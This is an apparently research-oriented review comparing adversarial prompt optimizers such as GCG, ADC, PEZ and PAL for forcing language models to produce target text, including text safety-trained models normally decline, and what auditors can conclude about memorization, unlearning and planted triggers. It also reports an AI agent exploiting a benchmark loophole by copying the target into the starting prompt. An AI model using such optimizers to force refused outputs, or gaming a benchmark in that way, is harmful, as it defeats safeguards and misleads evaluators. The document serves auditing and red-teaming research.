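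ADC's average loss on Gemma-2-2B was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it may well have forced some of the random targets exactly. For these targets, *Claudini* reports only losses, not the number of exact matches.

Working prompts exist for most of these targets, at least on Qwen-2.5. A 15-token prompt has room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them, and the benchmark has no rule against this. Within eight attempts, an AI agent running GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target into the starting prompt, and the average loss on new targets fell to 0.04, below the 0.069 threshold that guarantees a match. The researchers excluded this result from the main comparison because it improves the starting point without improving the search. None of the 33 published methods came close to that loss on Qwen-2.5, so their high losses reflect weak searches more than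 impossible targets.

### Why PGD and ADC keep up with GCG

The common budget helps explain the tie. ADC normally runs 16 starting points at once, which takes 96 units of computation per step by the earlier count, compared with 1,030 for GCG. If both ran the same number of steps, ADC would use about a tenth of GCG's computation. With $10^{17}$ operations on a 7-billion-parameter model, ADC gets about 6,000 steps and GCG about 550. Each ADC step can also change the weights at all 15 positions, while a GCG step replaces one token.

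But the budget can't explain everything, because PEZ takes even more steps than ADC and still fails. A likely reason is that PEZ runs the model on real tokens but applies the gradient to a separate stored vector, so even a tiny step may not lower the loss of either the vector or the tokens. PGD and ADC run the model on the current mixture of tokens and apply the gradient to the weights that produced that mixture. A small enough step therefore lowers the mixture's loss, and the method can push the mixture toward single tokens over many steps.

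One experiment roughly tests this idea. An AI agent in *Claudini* modified ADC to use a straight-through estimator, as PEZ does. The estimator runs the model on discrete tokens but applies the gradient to the continuous weights as if they had not been rounded. On Qwen-2.5, this version of ADC had a loss of 11.9, almost the same as PEZ and a uniform guess.

That result comes from a single attempt, and the agent didn't try any other settings. Two modifications unrelated to straight-through gradients did about as badly. The version that set the limit on nonzero weights separately for each position ended at 12.1, and the version that used only the signs of the gradients ended at 10.7, so ADC seems easy to break in general. GBDA also counts against the explanation, because it too computes its gradients at mixtures and does no better than PEZ. But it adds random noise to every mixture and optimizes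 through a softmax, and either could account for its failure.

GCG, PGD and ADC tie on average, but their results differ widely between models. PGD has a lower loss than GCG on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-2, and ADC has a lower loss than GCG on the other three. Several improved versions of GCG do better than all three methods on average. The best of them, with an average loss of 3.23, multiplies part of the gradient by a constant during backpropagation. Coordinate search therefore still came first among the published methods with their original settings.

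### What AI agents built from ADC

The researchers also let AI agents invent optimizers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the code and losses of all the published methods. In each round, it wrote a new method, ran it on five random targets and read the result. After 100 experiments, the two best methods, v53 and v82, both versions of ADC, had an average loss of 1.85 on new targets.

The main change, called LSGM, came from the improved GCG variant with the loss of 3.23. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a vector that also passes straight to the next layer, so the gradient flows back both through the layer and around it. LSGM multiplies the part that goes through the layer by a number below 1. This deliberately makes the gradient inaccurate, so gradient accuracy can't be the only difference between a good relaxation and a bad one. LSGM didn't help every relaxation. When the agent added it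 to PGD on Qwen-2.5, the loss was 8.66, compared with 7.12 for the original PGD on a different set of targets.

The agent also changed how ADC combines its parallel starts. The original averages the loss over 16 starts, which divides each start's gradient by 16, and makes up for this with a learning rate of 160. The new version adds the losses instead, so the number of starts no longer affects the size of each step. In v63, a closely related method whose settings the paper gives in full, the agent used 6 starts and a learning rate of 10, which gives the same step size per start as the original, since $160/16 = 10$. But 6 starts use less computation per step than 16, so v63 can take about 16,000 steps where ADC takes 6,000.

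A separate agent running Kimi K2.6 also combined ADC and LSGM, with different settings. Its loss on Qwen-2.5 was 0.24, about the same as v82's. This is some evidence that the combination is good, but both agents started from the same library of methods and results, so the two findings aren't independent. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library.

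The table compares the agents' best methods with published methods whose settings the researchers tuned automatically. I-GCG is the family of GCG variants that introduced LSGM.

| Optimizer | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v82 (from ADC) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| v53 (from ADC) | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
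| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |

On Llama-2, ordinary GCG with tuned settings beats both of the agents' methods, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the original ADC, at 0.27, beats every other method in the table. The agents' lead comes mostly from Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3. Overfitting to the development models can't fully explain that lead, because the agents never used Llama-3 during development.

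### Did anyone tune PEZ?

The researchers probably tuned PEZ, but they don't report the result. They tuned the 25 methods with the best average losses, using an automatic search that tried 100 combinations of settings for each method on Qwen-2.5. They left out one method that would have required a search over helper models. PEZ ranks 25th in the full table and 24th without that method, so it qualifies. But they ran only the 12 best of the tuned methods on new targets, and PEZ isn't one of them.

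If they chose those 12 by results on Qwen-2.5, tuned PEZ did worse on that model than all 12. The weakest of them had a loss of 9.12 on new targets, compared with 11.98 for PEZ before tuning. Tuning may therefore have moved PEZ's loss a little below that of a uniform guess, but probably not close to GCG's.

Tuning on one model can also make a method worse on others. ADC's tuned settings lowered its loss on Qwen-2.5 from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models. On Llama-2 the loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89, worse than a uniform guess. GCG's tuned settings improved it on all five models. An auditor with a new model and no time to tune would be safer with a version of GCG. An auditor who can do a hundred trial runs on that model may do better with a method derived from ADC.

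Two runs with the same number of operations can also take quite different amounts of time, because GCG can evaluate its candidates in parallel, while PEZ has to run its 95,000 steps one after another.

### Fourteen optimizers on ordinary text

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a similar comparison with newer models. Their targets were ordinary sentences, again ones that a safety-trained model would normally decline to write. They tested 14 optimizers on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. Each optimizer had $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations to find a 20-token prompt, about as many as a standard GCG run uses. Each ran 45 times per model, with three random starts for each of 15 targets.

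They ranked the optimizers in each run by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks. An optimizer that won every run would have a mean rank of 1, and an average optimizer would have a mean rank of 7.5. Two optimizers differ significantly if their mean ranks are more than 1.48 apart.

| Optimizer | How it differs from GCG | Approximate mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Draws candidates slightly differently and measures 128 per step | 3 |
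| MAC | Averages the gradient over recent steps and measures 256 candidates | 3.5 |
| GCG | | 4.5 |
| RAL | Replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers and measures 32 candidates | 5 |

PEZ and GBDA did worse than all four. HotFlip, which relies on the gradient estimate and never measures a candidate, came last by a significant margin. This agrees with *Claudini*, but Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test PGD or ADC. Their result that continuous relaxations do badly covers only PEZ and GBDA, the two that had also done badly on random targets.

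The most surprising result is that RAL, which uses no gradient, does not differ significantly from GCG. The budget explains much of this. Each RAL step measures 32 candidates, which takes 64 units of computation, so RAL can take about 16 steps for every GCG step and accept up to 16 swaps where GCG accepts one. The gradient still helps somewhat. PAL, which has a similar design but uses the gradient, ranks about two places higher than RAL. That gap exceeds the 1.48 needed for significance, although PAL also measures four times as many candidates per step.

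The ranking barely changed when Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the budget to a third or a tenth. Its correlation with the full-budget ranking was 0.98 and 0.91 respectively, where 1 means an identical order. At a thirtieth of the budget the correlation fell to 0.58, so the order is much less reliable for very short searches, although PAL was still first and HotFlip last.

They also had the models generate text from the optimized prompts and measured its word overlap with the targets. Optimizers with better ranks almost always had higher overlap (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.96). Overlap counts partial matches, so it doesn't show how many targets each optimizer forced exactly.

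The same 14 optimizers ranked in nearly the same order on a very different task. Search engines often use an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Ben-Tov and Sharif added 30 optimized tokens to a passage to bring its vector close to those of a set of queries. On four embedding models, the optimizers' ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on forcing text. PAL came first with a mean rank of 2.31, followed by MAC with 2.48 and GCG with 3.14.

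### Image prompts

PEZ has its best results on the task Wen and colleagues designed it for, finding a prompt that describes a picture. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* compares PEZ with GCG, a random search without gradients, and AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time. The researchers generated pictures from 100 existing prompts, and each method searched for the text with the highest CLIP similarity to a given picture. They then generated new pictures from the recovered texts and compared these with the originals.

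On CLIP similarity, the score that every method was optimizing, GCG and a version of AutoDAN that favors readable text did best, and PEZ was a close third. But PEZ's pictures were more similar to the originals than those from GCG or random search, so part of GCG's advantage on CLIP similarity probably didn't carry over to the image generator. The paper concludes that CLIP similarity is a poor stand-in for what an image generator will draw. Captions from an ordinary captioning model, which does no search, led to pictures slightly closer to the originals than PEZ's on one of the two measures of picture similarity and about as close on the other.

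PEZ, GCG and random search each ran for 3,000 steps, which gave GCG about 170 times as much computation as PEZ. The progress curves allow a rough correction for this difference. GCG and random search found nearly their best prompts within about 20 steps and then improved very slowly. PEZ's whole run takes as much computation as 17 or 18 GCG steps, and GCG had made most of its progress by then. At equal compute, PEZ and GCG would probably have had similar CLIP scores.

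PEZ's curve also had a different shape. Its average prompt scored well below those of the other methods, but it occasionally jumped to a prompt about as good as theirs. It left these prompts just as quickly, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B, so it did well only because the researchers kept the best prompt from the entire run.

The researchers point out that Zou and colleagues found PEZ useless for forcing text, and leave the contrast as an open question. The score probably explains much of it. CLIP turns the whole prompt into a single vector and scores it by the cosine of its angle to the picture's vector. Suppose the cosine is 0.35, and replacing a token turns the prompt's vector by 20 degrees in a direction unrelated to the picture. The new cosine is about $0.35 \times \cos 20^\circ = 0.33$, so the prompt still describes the picture, only slightly less well.

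The kind of error that projection makes is much more harmful when the goal is an exact string, because one wrong token spoils the completion. For example, if a replacement leaves the probabilities of nine target tokens unchanged but lowers the tenth from 0.9 to 0.1, the prompt almost certainly fails.

Many different prompts can also score well on similarity. For one picture of a green goblin in a tree, the methods returned quite different lists of words. PEZ's included "orc", "goofy" and "smiling", GCG's included "greener" and "trees", and the random search found "goblin", "oaks" and "grassy". An optimizer that misses one good word can use another. A random ten-token target rarely allows this, because the model must predict one particular token at each step.

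The embedding models are a problem for this explanation, because their score was also a cosine similarity, yet the methods ranked much as they did on forced text. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the methods were. If a smooth score keeps every method close to the best, PEZ can lose nearly every run and still find a prompt that is almost as good. The image results fit this reading, since GCG also beat PEZ on the CLIP score, but by a small margin.

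## What can an auditor conclude from a search that fails or succeeds?

A failed search is mostly evidence about the optimizer. A successful one proves that the prompt it found works, but gives little evidence of why it works or whether anyone would type it.

### When a search finds nothing

Without running a search, an auditor can often show that a forcing prompt exists. If the prompt may be longer than the target, it can contain the target and a short instruction to repeat it, and a capable chat model will usually comply. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct "repeat after me" prompts for 3,000 texts from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model reproduced both groups at the same rate.

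Optimizers still miss prompts that make the model copy the target, judging by the high losses of all 33 published methods on Qwen-2.5 in the *Claudini* benchmark. Copying probably lowers the loss only when several parts of the prompt are in place. One correct target token among random ones does little to make the model repeat it, so the swap that inserts it may not lower the loss.

How much a failure should change an auditor's mind depends on how often the method finds a prompt that exists. If that happens with probability $q$, and the auditor starts with a probability $\pi$ that some prompt forces the target, the probability after a failed search is

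$$\frac{\pi(1-q)}{1-\pi q}.$$

GBDA passed 3.1% of the tests in which Carlini and colleagues knew a solution in advance. If it finds existing prompts at that rate ($q = 0.031$), and the auditor starts with a 50% probability that a prompt exists, a failed search lowers that probability only to 49%. A failed search by a method that finds 90% of existing prompts would lower it to 9%.

Restarts raise $q$, though perhaps not by much. If each start had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 20 starts would succeed 47% of the time. But if a target is hard to reach from any starting point, all of them are likely to fail.

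The repetition argument doesn't apply when the prompt must be shorter than the target, when the auditor bans tokens that appear in the target (as Jones and colleagues do), or when the model has been trained to refuse requests for the text. In those cases, a failed search may mean that the search was weak or that no prompt exists. For one-token targets, a weak search is more likely, since Bhargava and colleagues found short working prompts for nearly all such targets they tested.

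Researchers who test neural networks against adversarial inputs have wrongly taken a failed search as evidence of robustness before. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes defenses that looked robust because the evaluators ran too few iterations, or because the defense obscured the gradients the search relied on. More careful tests found much lower robustness.

### When a soft prompt succeeds

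A successful soft prompt shows that some input vectors produce the completion, but not that a typed prompt can produce it or that the completion was in the training data.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the second point in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular information, and some auditors check it by looking for a soft prompt that brings the information back. One benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors the original models cannot have encountered. For each question, the researchers appended soft vectors and optimized them until the model gave the target answer, doubling the number of vectors (up to 16) whenever 3,000 steps weren't enough.

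| Model's history | Average vectors needed, Llama 2 | Average vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

If the test measured stored information, the models in the first row should have needed many more vectors than those in the second, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The standard deviations were above 3, so the experiment could have missed a small difference, but one that small would not help an auditor judge a single model. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

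Chen and colleagues then used soft prompts to force strings of random characters. One vector could force 150 characters, and ten vectors could force more than 400. A random 400-character string from their 94-symbol alphabet contains about 2,620 bits. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 655,360 bits, so the vectors can encode the whole string and the model only has to decode it. Ten real tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold about 150 bits. Therefore, at most one such string in $10^{744}$ can have a ten-token hard prompt.

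There is also a theoretical reason to expect soft prompts to succeed. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this property one network component at a time, because a chain of surjective components is itself surjective. Some weights break the property. For example, an attention layer whose value matrix is zero can output only zeros. If a network is surjective, a suitable input vector exists, but it need not be close to any token.

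*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) defends soft prompts as a worst-case test, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can feed it vectors. It reports recovering supposedly deleted facts from unlearned models using targets that did not contain those facts. This answers much of the objection that the optimizer can write the answer into the vectors, which applies when the target is the answer itself. If the target is only a neutral opening, the model has to supply the rest. A model that guesses well may still do so without having stored the facts, so the test needs a comparison with a model that never saw them.

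If people can reach a model only through a text box, no user can carry out an attack with a soft prompt. A failed soft search would be more informative there than a successful one, because the best soft prompt is at least as good as the best hard one. But soft searches can get stuck too. Chen and colleagues had to restart some of their random-string runs, although never more than ten times for one string.

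### When a hard prompt succeeds

If a search finds a hard prompt that forces a completion, the auditor can conclude that a user could force it by typing that prompt. The prompt may not resemble what users actually type, or a trigger that someone planted. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning searches forced nearly every target but recovered none of the planted triggers.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, studied how different two prompts can look while having the same effect. They took an ordinary prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 outputs from the model, and searched for another prompt $p$ that makes those outputs as likely as possible. The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of outputs $d$:

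$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\ln P(d\mid p^*) - \ln P(d\mid p)\big].$$

The divergence is zero when both prompts have the same effect. Its first term doesn't depend on $p$, so minimizing the divergence means minimizing the summed target loss over the 100 outputs. The search is therefore the same as for a forced completion, but with 100 targets instead of one.

One experiment ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 100 prompts from a public instruction dataset. The search started either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the outputs (a warm start). Warm-started GCG came closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's own guess in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for cold-started GCG.

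| Original prompt | Divergence of GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| "Describe the star formation process." | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform" | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| "I started eating healthier." | 41.8 | 23.9 |

The optimized prompt for the first row was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Its divergence of 3.7 means that a typical output of the original prompt is about 40 times less likely after the optimized prompt ($e^{3.7} \approx 40$). The same output is about 270 million times less likely after GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", because the guess asks for something slightly different and the difference adds up over a whole answer. The last row shows that the search sometimes fails, which Melamed and colleagues attribute to GCG being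 unstable.

Making the prompts more readable didn't improve them. Prompts optimized with a fluency penalty did worse than the plain warm-started ones 70% of the time, and removing about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in English text didn't significantly change the divergence. The strange tokens also affect the output. Across the models tested, replacing a single token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the output more in the optimized prompts than in the originals.

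The garbled prompts often worked on other models. The researchers gave the 100 prompts found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 grade, on a scale of 1 to 3, whether each response answered the original prompt. The top grade went to 75 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4, 54 from Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna-7B itself. This grading is a more lenient test than the divergence, because a response can answer the original prompt without being one that prompt would have produced. Part of the transfer may come from readable words left over from the warm start, such as "aerate soil".

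A second transfer test used cold starts and the Pythia models, which differ only in size. Prompts found on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had a divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Prompts found on the large model had a divergence of 19.7 there and 18.0 on the small one. Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer well from large models to small ones and badly in the other direction. The contrast is weaker when transferred prompts are compared with prompts found directly on the receiving model, since the transferred prompts were 35% worse on the small model and 44% worse on the large one.

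An appendix repeats the reconstruction with soft prompts. For a single original prompt on Pythia-1.4B, the researchers ran gradient descent from random embeddings, using different numbers of sampled outputs, and measured the soft prompt's divergence from the original on 100 held-out outputs. The divergence approached zero as the number of sampled outputs grew. This result comes from one prompt on one small model, and the researchers kept the best of 200 passes. It still suggests that enough outputs can determine what a prompt does, even though the vectors found need not project onto its words.

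### Memorization measured by the shortest forcing prompt

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorized if it is longer than the shortest prompt that forces the model to produce it. Nobody can test every short prompt, so their algorithm, MiniPrompt, estimates the length of the shortest one by running GCG repeatedly. The first run starts from five random tokens and takes up to 200 steps. After a success, MiniPrompt tries a prompt one token shorter, and after a failure, it tries one five tokens longer.

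For example, GCG might fail at five tokens, succeed at ten, nine and eight, and then fail at seven. The search would try twelve tokens next, but it has already found a shorter prompt, so it stops and reports eight. For a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 3. If GCG missed a six-token prompt, the true ratio is at least 4.

Search errors can only make a model seem to memorize less than it does, because a search can miss a short prompt but can't find one that doesn't exist. A weak optimizer makes this error larger. With PEZ in place of GCG, the test would probably classify almost nothing as memorized, since PEZ forced none of Zou and colleagues' 100 texts. A model owner who wanted to report little memorization would therefore have a reason to choose a weak optimizer. Comparisons between models are also less reliable if the optimizer works better on one than on another.

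Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether their results depended on GCG by replacing it with a random search. The random search found slightly longer prompts but the same pattern across four kinds of text, so the pattern doesn't depend on GCG's gradients. On Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotes had a compression ratio above 1, compared with 11% of paraphrases of the same quotes. Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data also had ratios above 1, but no random strings or sentences from news articles published after the models' training did.

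The random strings are a weaker control than they seem, because even a perfect optimizer would probably have found no shorter prompt that forces any of them. By the earlier counting argument, prompts shorter than the target can force at most about one in $V$ of all random targets, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With $V$ around 50,000, the chance that any of the 100 random strings had a shorter forcing prompt was at most about 0.2%.

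The news sentences are a real test, but a later experiment gave a different result. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of search on Llama 2 13B and found a prompt shorter than the target text for a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model can't have memorized Brunson's remark, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization. Ordinary sentences are partly predictable, and a good optimizer needs to supply only what the model can't predict. As optimizers improve, they miss fewer prompts but produce more of these false positives.

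Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each text with $N$ similar texts that the model can't have seen, put through exactly the same procedure. If $k$ of these controls score at least as high as the text, its p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{N+1}.$$

A passage whose ratio beats those of all 99 controls gets a p-value of 0.01. If the controls are comparable, an auditor who claims memorization only at $\hat p \le 0.01$ will wrongly flag at most 1% of unseen texts. A weak optimizer lowers the scores of both the passage and the controls, so it causes missed cases but doesn't raise the rate of false claims. The correction from controls can be large even without optimized prompts. For example, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

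If a passage fails the test, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model memorized it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise doesn't treat a failed extraction as proof that a model hasn't memorized a text.

### Recovering the prompt that someone typed

A prompt that forces a completion may differ from the one someone used. The completion alone is usually not enough to recover the original prompt, because many prompts lead to the same text. The model's internal activations contain far more information about the original prompt.

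*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The proof covers standard transformer language models with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and any finite number of gradient descent steps. "Almost surely" means exceptions have probability zero, although someone could build one on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. In the paper's experiments, none of the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 prompts had the same activations in any model tested.

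The SIPIT algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations of one layer. It needs the activations at every position, which an attacker might get from a leaked cache or from a service that splits a model between several computers. Like Qu and colleagues' method, SIPIT works from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens one at a time, in an order guided by the gradient, and keeps the first whose activation matches the recorded one within a small tolerance.

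Testing candidate tokens one position at a time takes at most about a million trials for a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in practice far fewer. The test on GPT-2 Small used 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of them made up of random tokens.

| Method | Tokens recovered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 seconds |
| The same procedure with candidates in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
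| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4-bit numbers, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. PEZ's failure reflects the structure of the problem as well as PEZ itself. PEZ changes all 20 positions at once and never confirms a token, whereas SIPIT settles each token before moving to the next.

An auditor who has only a completion can't use SIPIT. The last token's activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work. The theorem also doesn't apply to soft prompts, since it compares sequences of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction. Language models are invertible if the input must be language, but an arbitrary input optimized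 to reproduce a model's output may look nothing like the original.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a search result only if the report states the following:

- The method, including the prompt length, any banned tokens, and whether the auditor fed the model vectors or text.
- The compute budget in arithmetic operations, since methods differ greatly in how much computation one step takes. The loss curve helps too, because a loss that was still falling when the run ended suggests too few steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six measures of this kind that detect failed optimizations automatically.
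- The number of restarts, and how many of them succeeded. One success in 50 starts and 50 in 50 both count as "found a prompt", but a failure on the next target means much more from the second method.
- The results on controls. A claim of memorization needs comparable texts that the model has never seen, while a claim that no prompt exists needs targets with a known solution.

An auditor can build the known-solution control with little compute by running the model on random prompts of the permitted length and using the outputs as targets. These outputs should be about as long as the real target, and the model should rarely produce them otherwise, or the control will be too easy. Suppose the auditor initially gives a 50% chance that a prompt forcing the real target exists. If the search forces 40 of 100 control targets and the real target is equally hard, a failure on the real target lowers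 that chance to about 38%. If the search forces none of the 100, the chance stays at about 50%, and the failure isn't worth reporting as a finding about the model.
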